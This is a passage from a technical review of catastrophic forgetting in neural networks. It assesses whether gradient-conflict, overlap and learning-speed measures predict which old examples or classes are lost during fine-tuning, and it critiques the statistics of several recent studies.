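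Evron and colleagues proved that a penalty using the full Fisher matrix, rather than EWC's one score per weight, prevents forgetting in linear regression if one set of weights can fit all the tasks, but can fail in linear classification. Suppose the old examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labeled positive, and the weights are (1, 1), so each margin is 1. The Fisher penalty is then the same in every direction in weight space. A new example, (−1, 0.5), needs an output of at least 1 and currently gets −0.5.

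The change with the lowest penalty is (−1.2, 0.6), which gives weights of (−0.2, 1.6) and makes the answer to (1, 0) wrong. Weights of (1, 4) would get all three examples right with margins of at least 1, but the squared distance to them is 9, compared with 1.8 for the first change. The penalty is the same whether an old margin rises or falls by a given amount. This is reasonable in regression, where any change in a correct output is an error, but in classification only a fall in the margin can make a correct answer wrong.

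The distance that the weights move, which appears in Doan and colleagues' limit on forgetting, is even less informative about individual examples because it is a single number for the whole network. In the worked example it is 1.2 for A, B, C and D alike, so it cannot rank them. It does limit the change in any output to 1.2 times the length of the input. But the original weights have a length of only 1.02, so no old example can have a margin larger than 1.02 times the length of its input, and this limit cannot guarantee that any answer stays the same.

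### Many new examples and many steps

The effects of different new examples can add up or cancel. After the update in the worked example, the weights are (−1, 1). Suppose the model then learns that the output for (0, 1) should be 3. The weights become (−1, 3), and the answers to B and C are right again, with margins of 0.30 and 0.05. If it instead learns that the output should be 0, the weights become (−1, 0) and A is lost as well. Doan and colleagues note that later tasks can compensate for changes caused by earlier ones, as in the first case.

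If 100 new examples each move an old output by 0.02, the total change is 2.0 when they all push the same way, but typically about 0.2 when their signs are random. An old answer with a margin of 0.5 would be lost in the first case if the push is against it, and would almost certainly survive in the second. The average strength of interference is the same in both cases, so predicting whether the answer is lost requires knowing the sign of each effect.

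Over a long run, each example's response changes too. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, studied this in language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They nudged the trained weights in eight directions at several points in a trial run, replayed the rest of the run, and recorded how the margin of each protected fact responded. The resulting linear model predicted the effects of further small nudges almost perfectly, but five forecasts of forgetting based on it failed the tests they had set in advance.

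Su and Zhang attribute the gap to how far the weights move. In the smallest model, the typical margin was 0.71 and moving the weights by one unit changed a margin by about 0.50, so the weights would have to move about 1.4 units to lose a typical fact. They had checked the linear model only for movements up to 0.08, about an eighteenth of that distance. Randomness in the updates alone would move the weights by about 0.77 over a 40-step run, so every run went beyond the range where they had checked the linear model.

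### Possible repairs

None of these gaps is a reason to reject the accounts, because adding information about each example could close several of them.

| Missing from the task-level account | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| How close each answer is to flipping | Estimate the change in the margin and compare it with the margin itself | A forward and a backward pass for each old example |
| Differences between the examples in an average | Keep a separate gradient for each old example | Storage that grows with the number of examples times the number of weights |
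| The way new examples combine | Add their signed effects, correcting for similarity among them | An inner product for every pair of examples |
| Changes in the gradients during training | Recompute them along the way | The training run itself, plus repeated passes over the old examples |

To add the margin, replace the gradient of the old loss in the first-order formula with the gradient of the margin:

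$$\Delta m_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\;\nabla m_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

The answer is predicted to be lost if the estimated fall in the margin exceeds $m_{\text{old}}$. Because the margin is a difference between two logits, its gradient, unlike the loss gradient, does not shrink merely because the network is confident.

The repair takes little computation if only the output layer is trained. Jin and Ren point out that the gradients then come directly from the activity of the last hidden layer, which a program can compute once and reuse. If the whole network is trained, the gradients take far more computation and storage. One model in their experiments has 780 million weights, and they checked it on 3,600 old examples. Storing one full gradient per example would take 2.8 trillion numbers, or about 11 terabytes at the usual 32-bit precision. Predicting every logit instead of one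 margin would take a backward pass for each word in the vocabulary at each position in the answer.

Running the updated model on the old examples needs only one forward pass each, so the repaired formula can take more computation than checking directly what happened to them. The formula saves work only if the same old gradients are reused for many updates, but they go out of date as the weights change. Computing a separate gradient for each example is slow even for small networks. In van de Ven's photograph experiment, training with the exact Fisher information took 972 seconds, compared with 667 with the batched shortcut.

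Su and Zhang's method combines the margin with measurements along the training path. For each fact, they compared $a$, roughly the smallest margin in the trial run, with $R$, a limit on how far changes in the fact's response during the run could shift the margin. Across 112 combinations of model, data and settings, 1,436 facts had $R$ smaller than $a$, and none of them was lost in repeated runs with the new data in a different order. Where $R$ was at least 16 times $a$, 63% of the facts were lost in at least one run. But most facts with $R$ larger than $a$ survived, so the comparison identifies safe facts much better than facts that will be lost.

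It also applies only to facts that survive the trial run, which is already a complete round of training on the new data. The measurements took as much compute as 38 more runs when training lasted 40 steps, and 68 more when it lasted 80. Without any theory, an engineer who repeats the training 59 times and never sees a fact lost can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk of losing it in any one run is below 5%. At 80 steps, those repeated runs take less compute than the measurements.

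## Do these explanations predict which examples are lost?

Researchers have tested the overlap and conflict accounts on individual examples, and their results disagree. In the largest test, on a language model with about a billion weights, overlap and gradient conflict were each at most faintly related to which old texts the model forgot. In a 2026 study of multiple-choice questions, most of the answers that models lost had gradients that pointed strongly against the new data. The studies measured different things, which explains part of the disagreement.

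### The association matrix

Jin and Ren built their association matrix to see how the damage to each old example depends on what the model learns next. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on one new task and measured the loss on every old example before and after. They then went back to the original model and did the same with the next task. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rise in log perplexity on the old example $x_j$ after training on task $i$,

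$$z_{ij} = \log\text{PPL}_i(x_j) - \log\text{PPL}_0(x_j),$$

where the subscript 0 marks the original model. A negative entry means that learning the task improved the model's predictions on that example.

The method requires the model's original training data, which many developers keep private, so the main experiments used OLMo, a family of language models whose pretraining text is public. The old examples were 141,876 passages of 2,048 tokens from that text, including Wikipedia articles, Reddit threads and books. The 85 new tasks included translation, summarising news and answering questions. Pairing each passage with each task gives about 12 million entries for each model.

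Jin and Ren trained on each task only once, but chance seems to have had little effect on the forgetting they measured. When they repeated eight tasks on the 7-billion-weight OLMo with a different random seed, forgetting in the two runs had a correlation of 0.94. If each run is a common pattern plus independent noise, a perfect forecast of the pattern would have a correlation of 0.97 with a single run, the square root of 0.94. Forgetting is less consistent between runs in image classifiers. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, the correlation between two runs in which images were fragile was only 0.37 to 0.59, so by the same calculation even a perfect forecast would reach about 0.6 to 0.8.

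### Four measures of similarity

Jin and Ren then compared the forgetting in the one-billion-weight OLMo with four measures of how each old passage relates to each new task.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The words in the passage and the task, with rarer words counting for more | −0.049 | −0.035 |
| Representation | The model's last-layer activity on the passage and the task | 0.021 | 0.017 |
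| Gradient with gradient | Minus the inner product of the passage's gradient and the task's gradient | 0.061 | 0.052 |
| Gradient with weight change | The inner product of the passage's gradient and the total change in the weights | −0.003 | −0.009 |

The representation measure is the closest to the overlap account, and the measure that compares gradients with each other is the conflict account's formula without the learning rate. Even this measure, the best one, explains only about 0.4% of the variation in forgetting.

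The last row is the strongest evidence against the first-order formula. It uses the distance and direction the weights actually moved over the whole run, so changes in the new task's gradient during training can't explain the failure. Only the old passage's gradient was measured at the start. If the loss changed linearly over that distance, the correlation would be close to 1. One plausible cause is the curvature that the formula leaves out, which Peng and colleagues found to matter a great deal in image networks.

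Another possible cause is that Jin and Ren compressed each gradient to save storage. They used a random projection, which multiplies the gradient by a table of random numbers to get a much shorter list. This approximately preserves inner products, but the typical error is proportional to the product of the two gradients' lengths, even when their inner product is small. With a list of 1,000 numbers, the typical error in the cosine of the angle between two gradients is about 0.03. If the true cosine is 0.01, that error is three times as large as the value being measured.

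The appendix also defines only one gradient for each task and does not specify how that gradient combines the task's examples. Opposite effects of different new examples could cancel in that gradient. The weight change does not have this problem, because it is the combined effect of all the steps.

A single correlation for the whole matrix can also hide a relation that holds within each task, as in this invented case with two tasks and three old examples.

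| | Example A | Example B | Example C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1: predicted → actual forgetting | 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 3 → 12 |
| Task 2: predicted → actual forgetting | 11 → 1 | 12 → 2 | 13 → 3 |

The measure ranks the examples perfectly within each task, but the correlation over all six entries is −0.94. Jin and Ren appear to have pooled the entries this way.

Their replay experiment offers a partial check, because replay involves only one task at a time. They mixed eight old passages into the training every 32 steps, then measured forgetting on 10,000 other passages that were never replayed. Choosing the replayed passages by gradient product was no better than choosing them at random. Favouring the passages that the model had forgotten most reduced forgetting, so a good ranking would have helped. However, the gradient method comes from work on selecting useful training data for a task,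 and the description doesn't make clear whether it favoured passages that conflicted with the new task or agreed with it. If it favoured agreement, the result provides little evidence about the conflict account.

### Forecasting lost answers with a kernel

In an earlier study, Jin and Ren tested a kernel forecast on a simpler problem, in which the new data are a single question the model had got wrong. The old examples came from 36 language tasks, with 100 from each. They kept the half or so that the model answered correctly, trained it on the new question alone, and recorded which old answers became wrong. Between 1% and 10% did, depending on the experiment.

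The forecast adapts the formula that Doan and colleagues used for a whole training run. Let $f(x)$ be the logits for an input $x$, and let $K(x,x')$ hold the inner products between the gradients of the logits for two inputs. If training on the new question $x'$ changes its logits by $\Delta f(x')$, the estimated change for an old example is

$$\Delta f(x) \approx K(x,x')\,K(x',x')^{-1}\,\Delta f(x').$$

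The program measures the change in the logits on the corrected question and uses the kernel to estimate how much of that change carries over to each old example. It predicts that an answer will be lost if the estimated logits no longer favour it.

When training changes only the output layer, the kernel depends only on the activity $h$ of the last hidden layer. For one-word answers, the share of the change that carries over is therefore

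$$\frac{h(x)\cdot h(x')}{h(x')\cdot h(x')}.$$

If $h(x') = (1, 2)$ and $h(x) = (0.3, 0.1)$, the share is 0.5/5 = 0.1, so a logit that falls by 3 on the new question falls by 0.3 on the old example.

When training changes the whole network, computing the exact kernel takes too many backward passes to be practical, so Jin and Ren kept the last-layer activities as a stand-in.

They compared the forecast with a rule that ignores the new question and flags any old example the model had often forgotten when they corrected its answers to other questions. The table gives the F1 scores. BART0 and FLAN-T5 are language models already trained to follow instructions.

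| Model | Part trained | Kernel forecast | Frequency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, 400 million weights | Output layer | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| | Whole model | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| FLAN-T5, 780 million weights | Output layer | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| | LoRA | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| | Whole model | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| FLAN-T5, 3 billion weights | Output layer | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| | LoRA | 0.18 | 0.41 |

When only the output layer was trained, the forecast beat the rule on two of the three models. This is good evidence that overlap can help predict which examples are lost when the kernel is nearly exact. Jin and Ren attribute the remaining errors to the first-order approximation and to training for more than one step.

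When training also changed the rest of the model, the forecast did much worse than the rule, and on the smaller FLAN-T5 it was not far above random guessing. The rule uses data on earlier forgetting, which the kernel forecast doesn't use. The forecast takes the new question into account, but that did not make up for the difference.

The failure is evidence against the stand-in but not against the full kernel, which Jin and Ren never computed. Similarity in the last hidden layer does not capture how the layers below it change. Jin and Ren also tried learning the similarity measure from past cases instead of taking it from the frozen model. This raised the scores for training the whole model to 0.57 on BART0 and 0.41 on FLAN-T5, though the FLAN-T5 score was still below that of the frequency rule.

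Their example of the two questions about losing weight shows why one share for all logits can be too crude. The drops in the two logits on the corrected question differed by 0.40, so a single share would have to be more than 0.175 to overturn the old answer's lead of 0.07. The actual shares were about 0.08 and 0.11, and the answer flipped only because they were different. (For longer answers, the forecast also combines changes at several word positions, so it is not limited to one share.)

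### Evidence that conflict picks out the lost answers

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* that favours the conflict account. They tested five language models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, on four sets of multiple-choice questions covering academic subjects, medicine, school science and common sense. For each model and question set, they used the questions the model answered correctly as the old examples. They then trained the model on the questions it had got wrong and counted how many of the old examples it now got wrong.

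They computed the inner product between each old question's gradient and the gradients of the new questions. They ranked the old questions with a negative product by its size, then compared the third with the strongest conflict to the third with the weakest. The table combines the four sets of questions. Its last column, calculated by subtracting the two published groups from the totals, covers the middle third and the old questions whose product was not negative.

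| Model | Share lost, strongest conflict | Share lost, weakest conflict | Share lost, all other old questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 41% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 45% | 1% | 13% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 24% | 0.5% | 9% |
| LLaMA, 1 billion | 73% | 4% | 21% |
| LLaMA, 3 billion | 21% | 3% | 5% |

Across all the models, 36% of the strongest third lost their answers, compared with 2% of the weakest third. The one clear exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was the 3-billion-weight LLaMA on medical questions, where the rates were 12.6% and 11.1%.

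Comparing only the strongest and weakest thirds exaggerates a relation, but not by enough to explain the difference between this result and the correlation of 0.061 in OLMo. If the correlation were that weak here and both quantities followed normal distributions, the loss rates in those thirds would be about 18% and 15%. The result also holds when the middle third is included. Predicting that the strongest third of all 15,402 old answers will be lost gives a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.68, for an F1 of 0.47. Choosing the same number at random would give an F1 of 0.22.

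However, the sign of the inner product did little to predict which answers the models would lose. The group sizes imply that about 94% of the old questions had a negative product, yet the models lost only 17% of the old answers. Most products may have been negative partly because the model had got all the new questions wrong, so training on them worked against the tendencies that produced its current answers.

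The size of the product depends on the model's confidence as well as on conflict. Confident correct answers have small gradients, the same effect that weakens EWC's importance scores. If two questions' gradients are at the same angle to the new gradient, the product can be about 40 times as large for a question whose correct answer has a probability of 0.60 as for one at 0.99. The strongest third would then contain many weakly held answers, which are easy to lose whatever the new gradient's direction. Yang and colleagues do not compare their ranking with one based on confidence alone, so the table doesn't show whether conflict or low confidence explains the losses.

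The training also suited the first-order formula. It used plain gradient descent with learning rates of at most 0.0000002, and the old and new questions came from the same tests. Jin and Ren's old passages were general text, mostly with no obvious relation to the new tasks.

Yang and colleagues also intervened on the conflict directly, with a method that freezes every weight whose old and new gradients have opposite signs and updates the rest. In the earlier two-weight example, with gradients of (2, 1) and (−1, 1), the method would freeze the first weight, and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower both losses by about 0.1.

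When the method computed its gradients from all the old questions, it lost none of the old answers in any of the 20 combinations. A test on the smallest Qwen model used half of the old questions to compute the gradients and the other half to measure forgetting. Across the four sets, ordinary training lost 396 of the held-out answers, replay lost 161 and the new method lost 106. This suggests that much of the conflict is common to many old questions, since avoiding it for one half also reduced forgetting in the other. But the average gradient of the first half did not protect the 106 answers that the method lost. As with gradient episodic memory, each step also tends to lower the old loss, so some of the benefit comes from further training on old material.

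### Ranking whole classes

Gradient measures have done better at predicting which classes a network forgets. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, studied image networks that learned new classes in stages while replaying some images from each old class. They sampled 1,200 stages from many different sequences based on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs. They measured forgetting as the proportion of a class's original accuracy that the network lost. Although the replay store held the same share of each old class's images, the gap between the most and least forgotten classes averaged between 0.55 and 0.71.

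They traced the differences to three kinds of interference, all measured in the output layer. For an old class $c$, let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on all its original training images. A competing gradient $v$ interferes with the class by

$$-\frac{v \cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|},$$

which is positive if a step along $v$ would raise the loss on the class. The researchers added up this quantity over checkpoints at the start of each stage and after every pass through the data.

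For *new-data interference*, $v$ is the gradient of the new classes' images, and the calculation uses only the weights that produce the old class's logit. In the earlier example, the network gives a cow picture with features (0.5, 1.0) a 0.4 probability of being a cat, so the picture's gradient for the cat weights is (0.2, 0.4). An old cat picture with features (1.0, 0.5) and a cat probability of 0.9 has the gradient (−0.1, −0.05). The interference is 0.04/0.112, or about 0.36. If the old picture's cat probability were 0.6, its gradient would be (−0.4, −0.2), but the interference would still be 0.36, because the formula divides by the length of the old gradient. In this simple case, the measure separates conflict from low confidence, which Yang and colleagues' ranking mixes together.

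*Self-interference* comes from the mismatch between a class's replayed images and its full set of images. Here $v$ is $r_c - g_c$, where $r_c$ is the gradient on the replayed images. *Cross-class interference* uses the same mismatch for the other old classes. The table shows how well each measure ranked the old classes by forgetting. Each entry is the range of average rank correlations over the second and third stages.

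| Measure | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New-data interference | 0.65–0.75 | 0.46–0.53 |
| Self-interference | 0.86–0.88 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Cross-class interference | 0.19–0.20 | 0.36–0.40 |
| All three combined | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.77 |

Self-interference is the strongest predictor, but it may be closer to a measurement of forgetting than a forecast. Substituting the mismatch into the formula gives

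$$\|g_c\| - \frac{r_c\cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|}.$$

If the network has fitted the few replayed images almost perfectly, $r_c$ is close to zero and only $\|g_c\|$ remains, the length of the gradient on the class's own training images. This length is large when the network currently classifies those images badly, so it is not surprising that the class also does badly at the end of the stage. Computing the measure also requires all the original images, which replay methods assume are no longer available.

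New-data interference is the most direct test of the conflict account. Its correlations are still substantial, but they fell to between 0.13 and 0.30 once Tamajo and colleagues controlled for the other two measures. The measures may overlap because new-data interference increases self-interference. When the researchers reran stages with different new classes but the same replayed images, starting weights and random seed, an old class had more self-interference in the runs where the new classes interfered with it more, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.76.

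A measure can rank classes well and still predict almost nothing about individual images, because averaging removes much of the variation that the measure doesn't explain. Suppose a measure gives every image in a class the same score, and that score correlates at 0.06 with the forgetting of single images. If the rest of the variation is independent from image to image, the score's correlation with the average forgetting of 100 images is about 0.5. The weak result for passages in OLMo and the moderate one for classes in Tiny-ImageNet could therefore both be correct. This doesn't explain why Jin and Ren's result differs from that of Yang and colleagues, since both studies scored individual examples.

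### When the gradients are measured

Conflict can change during training, so a measure taken at the start may miss it. Tamajo and colleagues tested an older measure of similarity, the average logit that the network gives an old class on the new images before training on them. By the third stage on Tiny-ImageNet, its rank correlation with forgetting was only 0.25, versus 0.46 for new-data interference. One measure uses logits and the other uses gradients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. They also found that their three measures predicted forgetting nearly as well when computed from only the early part of a stage, so a forecast might need only a short trial run.

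In an experiment with common and rare classes, Nguyen and colleagues found that the gradients of the two groups conflicted throughout a single training run. The updates favoured the common classes until about step 200, when the loss on those classes had levelled off, and then favoured the rare ones. One could not have told from the conflict alone which group was being harmed at a given step.

Recomputing the gradients is no guarantee of a good forecast either, as Zheng and colleagues' results with a constant learning rate showed.

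Late measurements have a different problem, because forgetting itself changes the gradients. When an answer goes from right to wrong, the error at its logit grows and so does the gradient of its loss. Yang and colleagues do not state when in training they measured the similarity. If they measured it after the models had lost the answers, the lost questions would tend to have the largest products even if conflict had not caused the forgetting.

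## Are some examples easily forgotten whatever is learned next?

The overlap and conflict accounts explain a lost answer by the relation between the old example and the new data. But some examples may be fragile in themselves, so that a network tends to lose them whatever it learns next. Jin and Ren's results hint at this, because a rule that flagged the answers a model had often lost before predicted forgetting better than a forecast that took the new question into account. If fragility belongs to the example, networks should lose much the same examples even if the type of network, the new task, or only the random seed changes. (The seed fixes a program's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.) Researchers have often varied the seed and the type of network, but seldom the new task.

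### Forgetting within a single task

In early experiments, Toneva and colleagues trained networks on one fixed data set at a time and counted forgetting events for each image. This effect is milder than catastrophic forgetting because every image stayed in the training data. The network loses an image through updates made for other images, and it can relearn the image the next time it comes up.

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* defines an *unforgettable* image as one that the network learned and never got wrong again. In MNIST, 91.7% of the handwritten digits were unforgettable in all five runs with different seeds. The share was 75.3% when the pixels were scrambled and 31.3% for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Unforgettable photographs showed their subject plainly, such as a plane in a clear sky, while the most forgotten ones were ambiguous or unusual.

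These shares depend on the number of runs. An image with a 90% chance of being unforgettable in any one run has a 59% chance of being unforgettable in all five runs, and only a 12% chance in all twenty. The number of forgetting events is better for comparing runs. Toneva and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.892 between the counts from two runs, and a correlation of 0.976 between the totals from two separate sets of five runs.

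These two figures fit together well. Suppose each image has a fixed tendency to be forgotten and each run adds independent noise. If single runs correlate at $r$, totals over $k$ runs should correlate at

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

With $r = 0.892$ and $k = 5$, the formula gives 0.976, the value Toneva and colleagues found. The forgetting was also too frequent to come from random disturbance. When they replaced the real updates with shuffled gradients, images were forgotten at most twice, and usually less than once.

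The ranking was also useful for training other networks. A new network trained from scratch without the least forgotten 30% of CIFAR-10 was about as accurate as one trained on all of it. Removing the least forgotten 35% lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, whereas removing images at random lowered it quickly. Half of the scrambled digits and 80% of the ordinary ones could be removed without much loss of accuracy. A larger network also did nearly as well without 30% of the photographs, although the ranking came from a smaller one.

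However, how easily a photograph is forgotten depends partly on whether its label fits the rest of the data. When Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of the photographs random labels, those photographs had many more forgetting events than with their original labels, and none was unforgettable.

One experiment by Toneva and colleagues came closer to catastrophic forgetting. They took 5,000 photographs that a network had forgotten at least once and 5,000 that it had never forgotten, and trained on the two sets in turn for 20 epochs each (an epoch is one pass through the data). Performance on the forgettable set fell sharply while the network trained on the unforgettable set, by more than in a control experiment with two random sets. Performance on the unforgettable set fell only slightly while the network trained on the forgettable set. The unforgettable photographs may be robust, or training on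 the forgettable ones may teach the network what it needs to classify them. The researchers suggest that the forgettable examples "support" the others, in which case the result would depend partly on the new data.

### Mislabeled, rare and complex examples

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, split a data set into random halves to separate learning from forgetting. They trained a network on the first half until it got every example right, then on the second half alone. A first-half example's *second-split forgetting time* is the epoch of training on the second half after which the network never classifies that example correctly again.

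One experiment on simulated data compared three kinds of hard example. Mislabeled examples had a randomly chosen wrong label, rare examples came from a group with very few members, and complex examples came from a group that is harder to learn. The network forgot the mislabeled examples quickly, the rare ones slowly and the complex ones not at all.

A linear model with three weights shows why. It outputs the sign of $w \cdot x$, and after the first half its weights are $(1, 1, -1)$.

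| Example | Input | Label in the data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | (1, 0, 0) | positive | 1 |
| Mislabeled | (1, 0, 2) | negative | −1 |
| Rare | (0, 1, 0) | positive | 1 |

The mislabeled example looks like a typical positive one in its first feature. The model fitted its wrong label using the third feature, an accidental detail that no other example shares. If the second half contains only typical examples, training keeps raising the first weight, because the usual loss keeps falling as a margin grows. Once that weight passes 2, the output for the mislabeled example becomes positive, so the model no longer gives the wrong label. The output for the rare example stays at 1, because no new example uses its feature.

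Real inputs also contain noise, which slowly changes the model's output for the rare example. Maini and colleagues prove that if a linear model is trained forever on the second half, its prediction for a rare example ends up close to random guessing. The model retains complex examples because the second half contains others like them.

On this explanation, how easily each of the three kinds is forgotten depends on what the second half contains. Mislabeled examples are forgotten quickly because the new data contradict them, as the conflict account predicts. The three kinds might well be forgotten in a different order if the new data came from another source.

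Real data gave similar results for wrong labels. A language model fine-tuned on film reviews soon forgot the sentence "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", which the data set labels as negative. In CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed, forgetting time ranked a mislabeled image as more forgettable than a correctly labeled one 94% of the time. Toneva and colleagues' count of forgetting events did so 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Maini and colleagues suggest that a network often learns mislabeled images so late in training that it has little time to forget them repeatedly.

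*Learning speed*, the share of epochs in which the network classified an image correctly during the first half, detected mislabeled images better than forgetting time on CIFAR-100 (90% against 87%) but worse on CIFAR-10 (90% against 94%). Mislabeled images are therefore usually slow to learn as well as quick to be forgotten.

For other hard examples, slow learning did not lead to forgetting. Maini and colleagues mixed handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photographs. The network learned many of the photographs as slowly as mislabeled images, but it did not forget the correctly labeled ones during later training. In an experiment with groups of 32 to 500 images, group size strongly affected how soon the network learned the images but had little effect on how soon it forgot them.

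The forgetting times also depended on the learning rate used for the second half. A large network could learn the new data without forgetting any of the old data if the rate was very small, but it could forget all of the old data if the rate was very large.

### Learning speed as a predictor

Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, reached a simpler conclusion, that networks forget last what they learn first. They divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into two tasks of 50 and trained ten networks on the tasks in turn, for 100 epochs each and without replay. The network always knew which task a test image belonged to. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the learning speed over $E$ epochs is

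$$\text{speed}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\mathbf{1}\{f_e(x) = y\},$$

where $f_e$ is the network after epoch $e$ of the first task. An image that the network gets right from epoch 10 onwards has a speed of 0.91, and one that it gets right only from epoch 60 has a speed of 0.41.

They counted an image as remembered if the network classified it correctly at the end of both tasks. They then grouped the first task's test images by the share of the ten networks that remembered them, and averaged the learning speeds in each group. The correlation between this share and the average speed was 0.995. They found the same pattern in CIFAR-10, in part of Tiny-ImageNet, in networks half and a quarter the size, and when the network was not told which task an image came from.

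The correlation of 0.995 overstates how well learning speed predicts whether a single image will be forgotten, partly because it was calculated from group averages. Images are grouped by how many of the ten networks remembered them, which gives at most eleven groups, and averaging hundreds of images in each group removes most of the variation between individual images. If 5,000 test images fell evenly into eleven groups, and average learning speed rose in a straight line with the number of networks that remembered the image, a correlation of only 0.3 for single images would become about 0.99 for the groups. The 0.995 could therefore come from either a strong or a modest relation for single images.

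The definition of "remembered" is a more serious problem because it excludes images that the network never learned. In this invented example, every network forgets exactly half of what it has learned, whatever the image.

| Kind of image | Learning speed | Networks that learned it | Networks that remembered it | Share lost once learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
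| Medium | 0.5 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 50% |
| Hard | 0.1 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 50% |

An image's learning speed and the number of networks that remembered it have a correlation of exactly 1, even though speed has no influence on forgetting. A proper test of whether learning speed is related to forgetting would use only the images that a network classified correctly after the first task, and compare the learning speeds of the ones it remembered with those of the ones it forgot.

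Hacohen and Tuytelaars also give evidence that avoids part of this problem. They sorted the images by learning speed and plotted whether most of the ten networks classified each one correctly after every epoch. When the second task began, the networks soon misclassified the slowly learned images but kept classifying most of the quickly learned ones correctly. Training images showed the same pattern as test images, and a network of this kind can usually fit nearly all its training images, so few of them should count as never learned. But a plot of majority votes doesn't show how strongly learning speed is related to forgetting for one image in one network.

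Toneva and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.56 between how late a network first learned an image and how often it forgot that image. This figure is for individual images, but it comes from training on a single task, so it is only a rough comparison for forgetting caused by learning a new task.

The published version, *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), keeps the main conclusion that quickly learned examples are less prone to forgetting. This is consistent with Maini and colleagues' result on complex examples if forgetting depends on the new data. The second half of the data in Maini and colleagues' experiment contained the same classes as the first and so kept supporting the slowly learned photographs, while Hacohen and Tuytelaars' second task contained other classes and gave no such support.

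### Choosing what to replay

Hacohen and Tuytelaars repeated the experiment with replay stores of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 images, or 4%, 12% and 40% of a task's training data. Networks with larger stores remembered most of the images that networks with smaller stores did, plus some that they had learned more slowly. The average learning speed of the remembered images fell almost linearly as the store grew, with a correlation of magnitude 0.966.

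This suggested a way to choose which images to store for replay. If the network will keep the images it learned quickest anyway and lose the slowest despite replay, the space is better used on those in between. *Speed-based sampling*, which the 2024 version calls Goldilocks, removes a set percentage of the quickest and slowest images and fills the store at random from the rest. The table compares it with random choice and two other methods: *herding*, which picks images whose features are close to their class average, and GSS, which picks images by how much their gradients differ. The figures are average accuracies over both tasks, with standard errors over ten networks.

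| Method | CIFAR-10, 4% stored | CIFAR-10, 40% stored | CIFAR-100, 4% stored | CIFAR-100, 40% stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.7 ± 0.1 | 95.0 ± 0.1 | 69.0 ± 8.9 | 79.2 ± 1.8 |
| Herding | 88.4 ± 0.1 | 94.5 ± 0.1 | 71.1 ± 9.5 | 79.0 ± 0.1 |
| GSS | 85.3 ± 0.1 | 95.6 ± 0.1 | 64.2 ± 5.0 | 80.1 ± 0.8 |
| Speed-based sampling | 89.0 ± 0.0 | 96.0 ± 0.1 | 71.5 ± 7.3 | 80.6 ± 1.1 |

The gain over random choice is small but clear on CIFAR-10, while on CIFAR-100 the gains of 2.5 and 1.4 points are smaller than the standard errors. Hacohen and Tuytelaars also found that speed-based sampling improved all eight continual-learning methods they tried it with, including gradient episodic memory.

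The best mix of quickly and slowly learned images depends on the size of the store. According to the text of the 2024 version, small stores should lean towards quickly learned images and large ones towards slowly learned ones, but the caption of the matching chart states the reverse. The results for the other methods fit the text. Herding favours typical images, which networks learn early, and beat random choice only with the small store. GSS favours images with large gradients, which networks learn late, and beat random choice only with the large store.

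Hacohen and Tuytelaars ran the most relevant test of whether fragility is a property of the example itself, keeping the first task the same and changing the second. They trained networks on 25 classes of CIFAR-100 and then on one of two other sets of 25. In further tests with 50 classes, the second task was either to tell how far the original images had been rotated or to memorize random labels for new images. The mixes that worked well for one second task also worked well for the others.

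This experiment is good evidence that an engineer can choose which images to store without knowing what comes next, but only indirect evidence about individual examples. It compares average accuracies and doesn't check whether different second tasks cause the same images to be forgotten. Two new tasks could damage different images among those learned at middling speed, and a store drawn at random from that group would help with both.

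### Do different seeds lose the same images?

Miit Daga and Swarna Priya Ramu, in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, tested how stable forgetting is in fine-tuned networks. They took networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs and trained them on either 2,064 retinal scans in seven classes or 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They trained only the output layer for the first five epochs, then the whole network for up to 45 more. Every image stayed in training, as in Toneva and colleagues' work.

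After each epoch, they recorded which training images the network got right. They then fitted a forgetting rate $\lambda$ to each image, assuming that the chance of a correct answer $t$ epochs after the network first learned the image is $e^{-\lambda t}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this chance is 37% after ten epochs.

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported a rank correlation of about zero between seeds because it compared the wrong images with each other. With the images matched correctly and the same training set for every run, the correlations were between 0.37 and 0.59.

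Two other results in the first version were hard to reconcile with a correlation of zero. Some species were forgotten more than others in every run, and the most forgotten were gulls, terns and warblers, which resemble many other birds in the collection, while the roadrunner was hardly forgotten. If networks forget gulls more than roadrunners in every run, the forgetting rates of individual images must correlate at least slightly between runs. The mistake did not affect the species averages, because the researchers could calculate them within each run without matching images between runs.

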